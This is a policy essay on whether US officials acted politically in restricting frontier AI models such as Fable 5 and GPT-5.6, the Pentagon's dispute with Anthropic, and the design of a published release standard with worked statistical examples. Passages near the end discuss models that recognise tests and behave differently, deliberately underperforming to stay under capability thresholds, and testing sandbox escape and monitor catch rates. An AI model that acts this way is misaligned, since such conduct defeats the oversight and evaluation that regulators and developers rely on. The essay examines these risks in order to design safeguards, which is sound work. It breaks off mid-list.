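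The most direct claim that the government acted politically concerns a Pentagon purchasing decision. Seventeen former national security officials told a federal appeals court in October that the Pentagon had a political motive for excluding Anthropic from military supply chains, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The five signatories named in the article, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, all held senior posts under Democratic presidents, though the group as a whole had served administrations of both parties. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said critics worry that the White House could politicise CAISI's work. Neither complaint is about the June decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so applying either one to those decisions would require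 further evidence.

### Three meanings of "political"

People use the word for at least three different things.

- **Favouritism:** an official helps or punishes a company because of who runs it, what it has said or whom it supports.
- **A policy aim:** an official uses the decision to serve a national goal, such as staying ahead of China, or an electoral one, such as avoiding bad news before a vote.
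- **A value judgement:** an official decides how much risk the public should bear.

An official might delay a model for a month to punish its maker, to give the NSA time to repair government networks, or because he thinks a 1% chance of a blackout is too high. The public can't tell which from the delay alone.

Value judgements are unavoidable, and national goals can be legitimate. Congress wrote export controls partly to serve such goals. But favouritism is improper no matter what the model can do, and using a safety power to manage headlines before an election would be an abuse.

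### Four tests of a decision

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can check how officials behaved.

1. **Prior criterion:** did officials state the criterion before they applied it?
2. **Written reasons:** did they explain in writing how the facts met it?
3. **Equal treatment:** did they treat similar models alike, whoever made them?
4. **Response to evidence:** did the decision change when the technical facts changed?

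The table applies these tests to four government actions. "Unknown" means the official documents and press accounts described so far don't settle the point, and it counts neither for nor against the government.

| Government action | Prior criterion | Written reasons | Equal treatment | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 (June) | None published | A letter to Anthropic without details of the concern | Doubtful | Partly; Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, but Anthropic had also made new commitments |
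| Request on GPT-5.6 (June) | None published | None published | Doubtful | Partly; Altman reported "many changes", but the published scores hardly moved |
| Review of GPT-6 Astra (by September) | None published | Unknown; OpenAI published reasons for its own decision | Unknown | Unknown |
| Request to test before UK AISI (September) | Partly; the June executive order already implied this sequence | Unknown | Unknown; it may not have applied to every developer or ally | Unknown |

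Astra came out after officials had finished the federal review framework, which was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the framework contains a criterion for release, officials may have told OpenAI what it was in advance, but the public could not have known.

The request to test models before UK AISI does is openly political, in that it serves a national aim. It concerns which government learns about a model first, so no test result would obviously change it. That doesn't make the request improper, but officials can't defend it as a finding about a model's safety.

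The missing criteria and reasons are serious faults, but they are weak evidence of a political motive. Suppose officials with a political motive withhold their reasons 90% of the time and officials with a purely technical motive do so 80% of the time, because both groups treat hacking ability as secret. Learning that officials gave no reasons would then raise an observer's probability of a political motive only from 50% to 53%. Unequal treatment would be stronger evidence, because secrecy doesn't explain it.

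On the published evidence, the government appears to have treated Fable 5 more harshly than GPT-5.6, even though Fable 5's published results were less worrying. Commerce forced Fable 5 offline over a bypass that Anthropic called narrow, when no tester had reported a universal jailbreak. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release in July, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

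Several non-political reasons could explain why the government treated the two models differently. OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6 beforehand. Fable 5 was already public and Anthropic had refused a request to pause, so Commerce could not get the same result by asking again. Fable 5 may also have been more dangerous than GPT-5.6 with its safeguards bypassed, though in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. By 9 July both models were publicly available, after their developers had tightened the safeguards.

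FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5, yet neither developer is known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. If those models were much worse at hacking than Fable 5, Commerce had a good reason to leave them alone. CAISI could show whether they were by publishing a comparison of the models' hacking abilities, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

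### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence that officials have punished Anthropic comes from a dispute over military contracts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

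Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security and let him bar its products from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

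Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Some of her reasons bear on motive:

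- The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.
- The government's lawyers backed away from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could reach into its models after the Pentagon had installed them. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
- The remaining objection was a lack of trust, which the memo based partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press.
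- On 4 March the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still negotiating. He wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

The designation did badly on all four tests, and in this case a judge had seen the internal record. Congress had already defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. The government put its reasons in writing after it announced the designation. It conceded that comparable products carried the same technical risk, and it kept defending the designation after giving up its main technical claim. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

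But a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Hegseth's separate designation of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's view of the risk was reasonable. The majority read the act as covering unreliable products even when their maker means no harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent.

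The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe. Claude had turned down requests from researchers at a federal agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That is a legitimate worry for an army, even about a well-meaning supplier, but the evidence was thin. Judge Lin described refusals, probably the same ones, that happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

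According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also found that Anthropic could be treated as a risk because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, nearly any company that supplies an AI model could be a risk, so it doesn't explain why Hegseth singled out Anthropic. The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes, but the appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim.

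On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

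Michael repeated the Pentagon's position on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's products "definitely" a risk because the company's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. A military buyer can reasonably reject a product it can't use as it wants, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But Michael objects that Anthropic restricts Claude too much, whereas Commerce objected in June that Fable 5's restrictions were too easy to get around.

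The June order also came from a different department, under a different law, more than three months later. Commerce was one of the agencies that took steps to follow Trump's ban on using Claude, but Judge Lin found too little evidence that the department had made a final decision. She did not rule on the export controls. Relations had also improved by June. Amodei and White House officials held talks about Mythos on 17 April, described in the court record as "productive and constructive", and the press reported around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model.

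The Pentagon dispute therefore makes it more plausible that officials would punish Anthropic again, but it doesn't show that they did so in June. In their October filing, the former officials called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of a pretext. By that standard, the Fable 5 order looks less like a pretext than the Pentagon's designation does, because the government had the Amazon researchers' report before it acted.

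### Who runs CAISI and whom it answers to

A politically motivated administration could also influence release decisions by choosing who runs the tests. CAISI's director Collin Burns lost the job in April, less than a week after starting. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned three months later. The administration did not explain his departure, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent institute, has since served as CAISI's acting director.

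Burns had a real conflict of interest. A testing centre loses credibility if its director recently worked for one of the companies it tests, and a neutral administration might also have objected. But it would more likely have checked his employment history before hiring him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. Whether his removal was favouritism depends on whether the White House would have removed a former OpenAI or Google employee in the same way. Outsiders cannot know that, but the removal came in the middle of the Pentagon dispute, so favouritism is a reasonable suspicion. Fall's resignation adds little to that suspicion, because no public evidence connects it to a dispute over a model.

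In November, the AP cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that some critics worry officials could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Those critics expect political pressure to make testing too lenient, whereas Anthropic's supporters fear that it makes the government too harsh. Both could happen, with different companies. If the informal reporting began only in the autumn, it can't explain the June decisions.

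Other people who spoke to the AP thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has little standing in Washington. The White House left it out of both the June executive order and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. If CAISI's testers really did consider Fable 5's original safeguards "extraordinarily strong", as Anthropic claims, being able to tell the White House directly might have made the June order less likely.

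That argument supports a formal reporting line better than an informal one. With a formal line, CAISI could record each instruction, and Congress could later ask whether anyone had told its staff to change a finding. A phone call from the White House may leave no record. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making CAISI a permanent unit in law, which would give its staff some protection while still letting them brief the president. Publishing test results would also help. ABC News compared CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data, which lets buyers and carmakers check whether its ratings make sense.

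### The evidence for a technical motive

The government acted on Fable 5 after outside researchers had shown in a report that they could get past its safeguards. The report counts against the idea that Commerce invented the concern, although an official looking for an excuse could also have used it. Before sending the letter, officials also asked Anthropic to pause. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Judge Lin found nothing in the record showing which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

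Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. Because this slowed Anthropic's largest rival, it suggests that officials weren't simply trying to hurt Anthropic. They may have wanted to appear even-handed, but OpenAI had reportedly been working with them on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, which makes it less likely that they came up with the restriction afterwards as cover.

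The request to OpenAI also fitted a wider change of policy. The administration first removed Biden-era rules on safety reviews of frontier models but had moved towards intervention by June, according to Semafor. Officials who had become more worried about hacking would have tightened their approach to every leading developer, and Anthropic happened to release its model first. This explains why both companies faced restrictions, but not why Anthropic's were much more severe.

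Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV. He could have kept the controls in place much longer if he had wanted to punish the company. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique and promised to cooperate with the government on current and future models. Lutnick was responding to technical evidence if the classifier persuaded him, but if it was the promise, he may have wanted the company's compliance more than a safer model. Anthropic's account of the negotiations doesn't establish which one persuaded him, and Lutnick has not published his own.

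A vendetta alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Fable 5 order. Officials seem to have had a real security concern, though they may have pursued it more harshly because the company was Anthropic. Internal records could help clarify their motives by showing, for example, whether Commerce considered asking for a new classifier before it cut off foreign users, or whether anyone raised the Pentagon dispute while drafting the letter. For GPT-5.6, the public evidence of favouritism is much weaker, although the secret customer list gave officials an opportunity for it.

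### Someone has to choose the acceptable risk

A defender of the government could reply that no release decision is purely technical. Testers can estimate how often a safeguard fails and what an attacker could then do, but someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

The reply is correct about value judgements. Suppose all testers agree that a month of public access to a model carries a 2% chance of a serious attack on a hospital network. An official who accepts up to 5% would allow the release, and one who accepts no more than 1% would not. They have the same data, and neither has made a technical mistake. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company's managers to make this choice for the public, since voters can remove a government.

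Critics are therefore asking for something impossible if they want officials to leave values out of the decision. For the same reason, Anthropic was making a value judgement when it put Fable 5 on sale. The company accepted some risk on behalf of people who had never used the model.

A value judgement about acceptable risk doesn't explain favouritism. If an official with a 1% risk limit blocks one company's model at 2% and then allows a rival's at 3%, the limit can't explain both decisions. The rival's model might bring a larger benefit, such as helping hospitals repair their networks, but in that case the official could say so and let others check.

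The need for judgement doesn't excuse hiding the limit either. A government that sets a speed limit also decides how many deaths to accept in return for faster journeys, but it posts the limit on a sign and applies it to every driver. A police officer who stops only the drivers who have criticised him can't justify this by saying that speed limits depend on values. Commerce could likewise have chosen a very cautious limit for Fable 5 and still told other developers what it was.

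### The same tests for developers

Commercial motives can distort a developer's safety decision as much as political motives can. A developer may favour its own product by judging it too leniently. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A company with commitments of that size needs revenue from its models, so it has a strong reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably.

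OpenAI's decision to designate Astra as Critical does fairly well on the four tests. The company had published its definition of Critical in 2025, though the wording was vague. It gave written reasons and many of its scores, and it restricted the model the day after its experts concluded they could not rule out Critical capability. Equal treatment is harder to judge, because OpenAI applies its levels only to its own models.

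OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does worse, since the company published neither a limit for unauthorised behaviour nor the model's failure rate. Anthropic likewise gave no figure for the classifier standard that held up some of its releases in November. Anthropic's earlier decision to drop its promise to pause unsafe development also fails the test of response to evidence, because under the revised policy a pause can depend on the company's lead over competitors, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is.

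Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter standard for anyone who controls a frontier system. They say a public answer about who can stop the system should include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has already used or tested. They also want the record to show who challenged the decision beforehand and whether the challenge changed anything. OpenAI's halt of GPT-6.1 provides a date and an example of a stop in use, but the public accounts don't include a measured failure rate or the name of the person who decided. The Fable 5 order comes slightly closer to meeting the standard because Lutnick signed the letter, but it also lacks a number.

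Companies also supplied much of the evidence about the government's conduct, including most of what is public about the Fable 5 bypass. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit if the public blames officials for the delays. The findings from the Pentagon case are more reliable, because government lawyers could challenge Anthropic's evidence in court and left much of it undisputed. The evidence about Fable 5 has not gone through a similar public challenge.

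## What a published standard would have to contain

A published standard would set release criteria before anyone knew whose model they would apply to. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it pointed out that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act.

Someone would still have to choose how much risk to accept. With a standard, they would make that choice once for all developers, and a company could find out months before a launch what its model had to achieve.

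### What each item would settle

The standard would need eleven items, most of which correspond to something people argued about in 2026.

| Item | What the standard would state | Dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Which models need a review, by a measure the developer can check for itself | Whether a developer has to ask the government before it can plan a release |
| Threat scenarios | Who attacks, with what skills and money, and to do what | Whether a model that is poor at hacking but good at biology needs a review |
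| Test conditions | Tools, computing power, time, number of attempts, and safeguards on or off | Which score counts when the same model gets several, as GPT-5.6 Sol did from METR |
| Comparison | The existing models and tools to compare with, and the date | Whether the Amazon bypass gave attackers anything new |
| Pass mark | The highest acceptable success rate, and how confident testers must be | Whether GPT-5.6's safeguards were good enough for the public |
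| Severity levels | A scale for bypasses | Whether the Fable 5 bypass was minor |
| Response | What the developer and the government must do at each level | Whether a minor bypass justifies withdrawing a product |
| Deadlines | Days allowed for tests, findings and repairs | When a release to approved customers has to end |
| Written reasons | Which result failed which criterion, with dangerous details removed | Whether officials treated two developers alike |
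| Appeal | A second test, then a court, each within a set time | What a developer can do about a faulty test |
| Retesting | The changes that cancel an earlier result | Whether a new classifier or a new version needs another review |

Some of these items are useless without others. A 1% limit on successful attacks means little unless the standard also states how long each attacker may try. A severity scale likewise needs a required response for each level. Without one, Anthropic and Commerce could have agreed that the Amazon bypass was of the lowest severity and still disagreed about taking Fable 5 offline. A standard might require a repair within 30 days at the lowest level, a repair within three days and a report to CAISI at the next, and suspension of the affected function at the highest. If the Amazon bypass had been rated at the lowest level, Anthropic would have had 30 days to train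 its new classifier while users kept their access.

A threat scenario has to be specific enough that testers know whom to recruit and what counts as success. "Cyberattacks" is too broad. A testable scenario would be "a person with two years' programming experience, $5,000 and a week obtains a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in common server software." Few developers work this way yet. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems.

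Deciding which models a standard should cover is hard because developers need a measure that means the same thing at every company. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a shared capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code.

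Training compute is easier to check. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic also thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Obernolte's bill would let officials raise the compute threshold, but its section on updating thresholds gives them no power to lower it, so the law could miss a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking.

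### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The writer starts with one claim about safety and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each.

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to Heron, an invented model, and claims that the release won't supply ordinary criminals with working cyberattacks. It could support this with three smaller claims:

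- **The safeguards stop nearly all attempts.** The evidence is a series of attacks by outside testers.
- **Monitoring catches people who keep trying.** The evidence comes from test accounts that misbehave on purpose.
- **Nobody can steal an unprotected copy.** The evidence comes from attempted break-ins to the developer's own network.

The developer also has to write down its assumptions, for example that ordinary criminals are no more skilled than the testers. If an intruder copies Heron's weights, the third claim is false and so the main claim fails too, however well the safeguards did in their tests. A list of benchmark scores wouldn't show that the main claim depends on the third.

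*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It also counts release to certain users and use for certain real-world tasks as deployment. A developer might therefore need one case for letting its own engineers use Heron and another for selling it to the public.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the model to pass. In September, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team must answer the report. The case then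 goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run.

A single veto protects against a group talking itself into a risky decision, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. It published the proposal on 28 September, the day it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but the guidelines would not have governed that decision. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out.

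Safety cases are also hard to compare. Two developers could each write a convincing case that their safeguards stop "nearly all" attacks, where one means 99.9% and the other means 95%. A standard that required a safety case would still have to specify what percentage of attacks the safeguards must stop.

### What existing rules and proposals cover

The most detailed reporting duties are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model when it puts the model on the market. The report must describe the model, its tests and its safeguards, explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The developer must update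 the report if the explanation weakens, and at least every six months for its most capable models. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how its practices meet the Code.

| Item | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Yes: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes: frontier reinforcement learning runs |
| Threat scenarios | Partly: it names four kinds of risk, and the developer writes the scenarios | Partly: misbehaviour by the model in training |
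| Test conditions | Partly: general requirements on methods, time and access | Partly: recommended methods |
| Comparison | Partly: lighter duties for a model no riskier than an accepted one | No |
| Pass mark | The developer sets its own | The developer sets its own, for example on how often a model recognises a test |
| Severity levels | No common scale for bypasses | No, though monitors give some alarms priority |
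| Response | Partly: the developer plans its own, and the Commission has powers under the Act | Yes: a run pauses if nobody answers a priority alarm in time |
| Deadlines | Yes, for reports and serious incidents | Yes, for answering alarms |
| Written reasons | Yes, from the developer | Yes: the safety case and the reply to the dissent report |
| Appeal | Left to the AI Act | The training team can answer objections, but no outside body hears a dispute |
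| Retesting | Yes, when the earlier explanation no longer holds | Partly: a problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause |

Both documents are strongest on procedure and weakest on the comparison and the pass mark, which the Fable 5 dispute was mainly about. The Code lets each developer set its own limit if it justifies that limit, so a cautious developer and a reckless one can both comply, although the Commission can challenge the justification.

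International standards leave a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, two of the main standards for managing AI risk, mostly address narrow systems and largely predate frontier models. They help an organisation set up a process for assigning responsibility, assessing risk and reviewing decisions, but they don't set a maximum success rate for a cyberattack. CAISI has the testing experience to propose one. Its assessments cover test conditions and comparisons, but it has not published what result would be good enough for release.

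Industry bodies may fill part of the gap. In a September post, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, covering both open and closed models (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 (Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). The three companies know more about the tests than most governments do, but they also share an interest in a pass mark that their next models can meet.

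Ziosi and colleagues treat deciding what risk is acceptable and deciding whether to deploy as separate steps, each with open problems. They sort these problems by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies aren't doing what everyone already recommends. This gives a rough order for writing the standard. Rules on deadlines, written reasons and appeals need no new science, so an agency could publish them next month. Setting pass marks for cyber safeguards requires agreement on methods, most of which already exist, while tests for loss of control still need research.

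### What crash tests and drug approval can teach

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if designed or used badly. He wants a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with technical tests before release and the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails them.

In the American frontal crash rating, testers drive a car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour and measure the forces on dummies. Every manufacturer knows the speed, the barrier and the scoring in advance. Under separate federal safety rules, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator buys some to check and can order a recall. An AI standard could also use fixed test conditions, a published scale and tests of the version released to customers. Testing the released version would catch a developer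 that had submitted a better-protected one for review.

Unlike a crash-test barrier, people attacking a model look for its weakest point, and once one of them finds a way in, others can copy it. A car that passes at 35 miles per hour will do about as well next year, but a model's unchanged safeguards may fail by then because attackers have learned more. A frontier model therefore needs both fixed tests and testers who improvise, and the result needs an expiry date.

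Drug approval is closer in some ways. A company normally has to name the main outcome of a trial before it sees the results, so it can't search afterwards for a measure the drug did well on. The trial compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, much as a marginal-risk test compares a model with existing tools. Regulators also approve a drug for a stated use and dose, which resembles approving a model for 50 hospitals but not for the public. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns a drug down, it sends the company a letter listing the problems.

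A drug trial can recruit patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, but no group of testers can represent all future attackers. Patients can also weigh a drug's benefits against their own risk, while a model can harm people who have never used it. A review of frontier models would also have to finish in weeks, because many models are out of date within a year. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to pass through the regulatory process at seven to eight years. The shorter review would detect fewer rare failures and depend more on monitoring after release.

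### Heron goes through a review

Heron's developer submits the model under the standard. Heron meets the compute threshold, and in a capability evaluation with the safeguards off, it writes working exploits for the server scenario. The developer may therefore release it only if the safeguards pass, which requires showing with 95% confidence that the harmful success rate is below 1%.

In each trial, a tester with the skills in the scenario gets one day and a fresh task, and tries to get a working exploit from the protected model. If Heron's true success rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no success in *n* independent trials would be 0.99^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the testers need a number of trials that would make such a clean result happen no more than 5% of the time:

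0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a success. If every attack fails, Heron passes.

Now suppose one of the 299 attacks succeeds. The observed rate is 0.33%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.6% at the same confidence level, so Heron fails. The standard has to state that a model fails if testers can't show that it is safe enough, even if, as here, they haven't shown that it is too dangerous.

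The developer will probably ask for more trials. With at most one success in 473 trials, the testers could again rule out a rate of 1%. But they must choose the longer test before they start. If they plan 299 trials and extend to 473 only when the first set contains exactly one success, a model with a true rate of 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A developer that could keep asking for extensions would raise that chance further.

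| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

A developer with good safeguards should prefer the longer tests. Even if Heron were ten times safer than the standard required, it would still fail the shortest test by chance about a quarter of the time. Stricter limits require more trials, however. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a success, so an agency might reserve that limit for scenarios in which one success could kill thousands of people.

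All these figures assume independent trials, so the standard would have to require different tasks, several teams and a limit on how often anyone can reuse a technique.

### The same results with another comparison model

Suppose instead that six of the 299 attacks succeed, and that the standard counts a success only if attackers couldn't have achieved it with a model anyone can download. The testers give the downloadable comparison model the same six tasks, with the same tools and time.

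| Comparison model | How many of the six it also solves | Successes that count against Heron | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model in March | 0 | 6 | Fail |
| Best open model in July | 5 | 1 | Fail |
| Best open model in September | 6 | 0 | Pass |

Heron's developer could fail in July, wait two months and pass without any change to Heron, its safeguards or the record of the 299 attacks. That might be reasonable, because by September criminals could get the same exploits without Heron. But it also means that an official who can choose the comparison after seeing the results can decide whether the model passes.

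The standard should therefore name the comparison model on the day the developer submits its own model. It needs an absolute limit as well as the moving comparison. Six successes in 299 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.9%, so Heron would meet a 5% limit but would fail a 3% limit even with the September comparison.

The US House of Representatives bill could settle the comparison differently. It excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Under that clause, Heron's developer might be able to cite a textbook or a public hacking tool, but not an open model's answers. However, another clause covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything an open model can do is publicly available. Courts might have to decide which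 comparison Congress meant.

After the July failure, the agency would have, say, five days to write to the developer, naming the scenario, the number of successes and the comparison model. The developer could repair the safeguards and resubmit Heron. Testers would then repeat the safeguard trials but not the capability evaluation, since only the safeguards had changed. If the developer thought a tester had wrongly marked a harmless script as an exploit, it could ask a second team to grade the transcripts within ten days. In the meantime, it could release Heron to a few organisations that maintain server software, if the standard allowed this after a failure of that size.

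### Gaming, ageing and missing tests

An agency can publish its criteria and still keep the test items secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. It could hold several thousand tasks, draw a few hundred at random for each review, and publish tasks after retiring them. Developers would know that Heron must resist attempts to get exploits for server software, but not which flaws the testers would use. If a model resists old tasks much better than new ones, the agency has evidence that the developer trained on leaked items.

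The agency can safely publish the pass mark for safeguards. A developer that works to get the success rate of attacks below 1% is doing what the agency wants, as long as the improvement extends to unseen tasks. The same isn't true of a capability threshold, which a developer could stay under by teaching its model to underperform.

Independent replication would also help. If a second team runs its own 299 trials with new tasks, a model with a true rate of 1% has about a 0.25% chance of passing both tests. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of failing at least one of them. If each test instead has 473 trials and allows one success, that chance falls to about 16%, so a standard that requires replication should also use the longer test. The second team adds much less if it hires the same attackers or uses the same techniques.

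Standards do age quickly, and an annual review is too slow to keep up. The best freely available comparison for Fable 5 changed completely between June and September. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically once an assumption stops being true. Heron's pass could lapse when the developer weakens a classifier, gives the model new tools or publishes its weights, and after six months in any case.

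The standard would also need an expiry date, and a rule for what happens if officials don't replace it in time. If every pass lapsed with the standard, an agency could halt all releases just by being late. But the expiry date would have no effect if the old tests stayed in force indefinitely. One compromise would let developers rely on an expired standard for releases to vetted customers but not to the public. The agency would then face pressure to update the standard both from developers who want to release publicly and from people worried about outdated tests.

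Loss of control, where the model itself acts against its developer, is harder to test for. The 299 trials work because a person is attacking and the testers can count successful attacks. A model that recognises tests might behave well in all 299 trials and badly in real use. More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve this, and researchers have no agreed test that would.

A standard could still require things that testers can check. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack the isolated environments in which it trains new ones, to see whether the attacking models can reach the internet. Its September guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do. An agency could ask for both, along with the share of planted violations that the monitors catch and a dissent report on the developer's argument. None of this proves that a model is under control, so the standard should record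 the result as "no agreed test" and attach a consequence, such as barring the model from running for long periods without a person who can stop it. Without a consequence, a developer could treat the missing test as permission.

### Who should apply the standard

Anthropic's June framework would have developers test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could increase the others. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire a qualified evaluator to publish a review of it. An agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random, so that developers couldn't shop for the most lenient one.

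Anthropic offers several ways to enforce this. In the most developed one, the agency can act on four grounds:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
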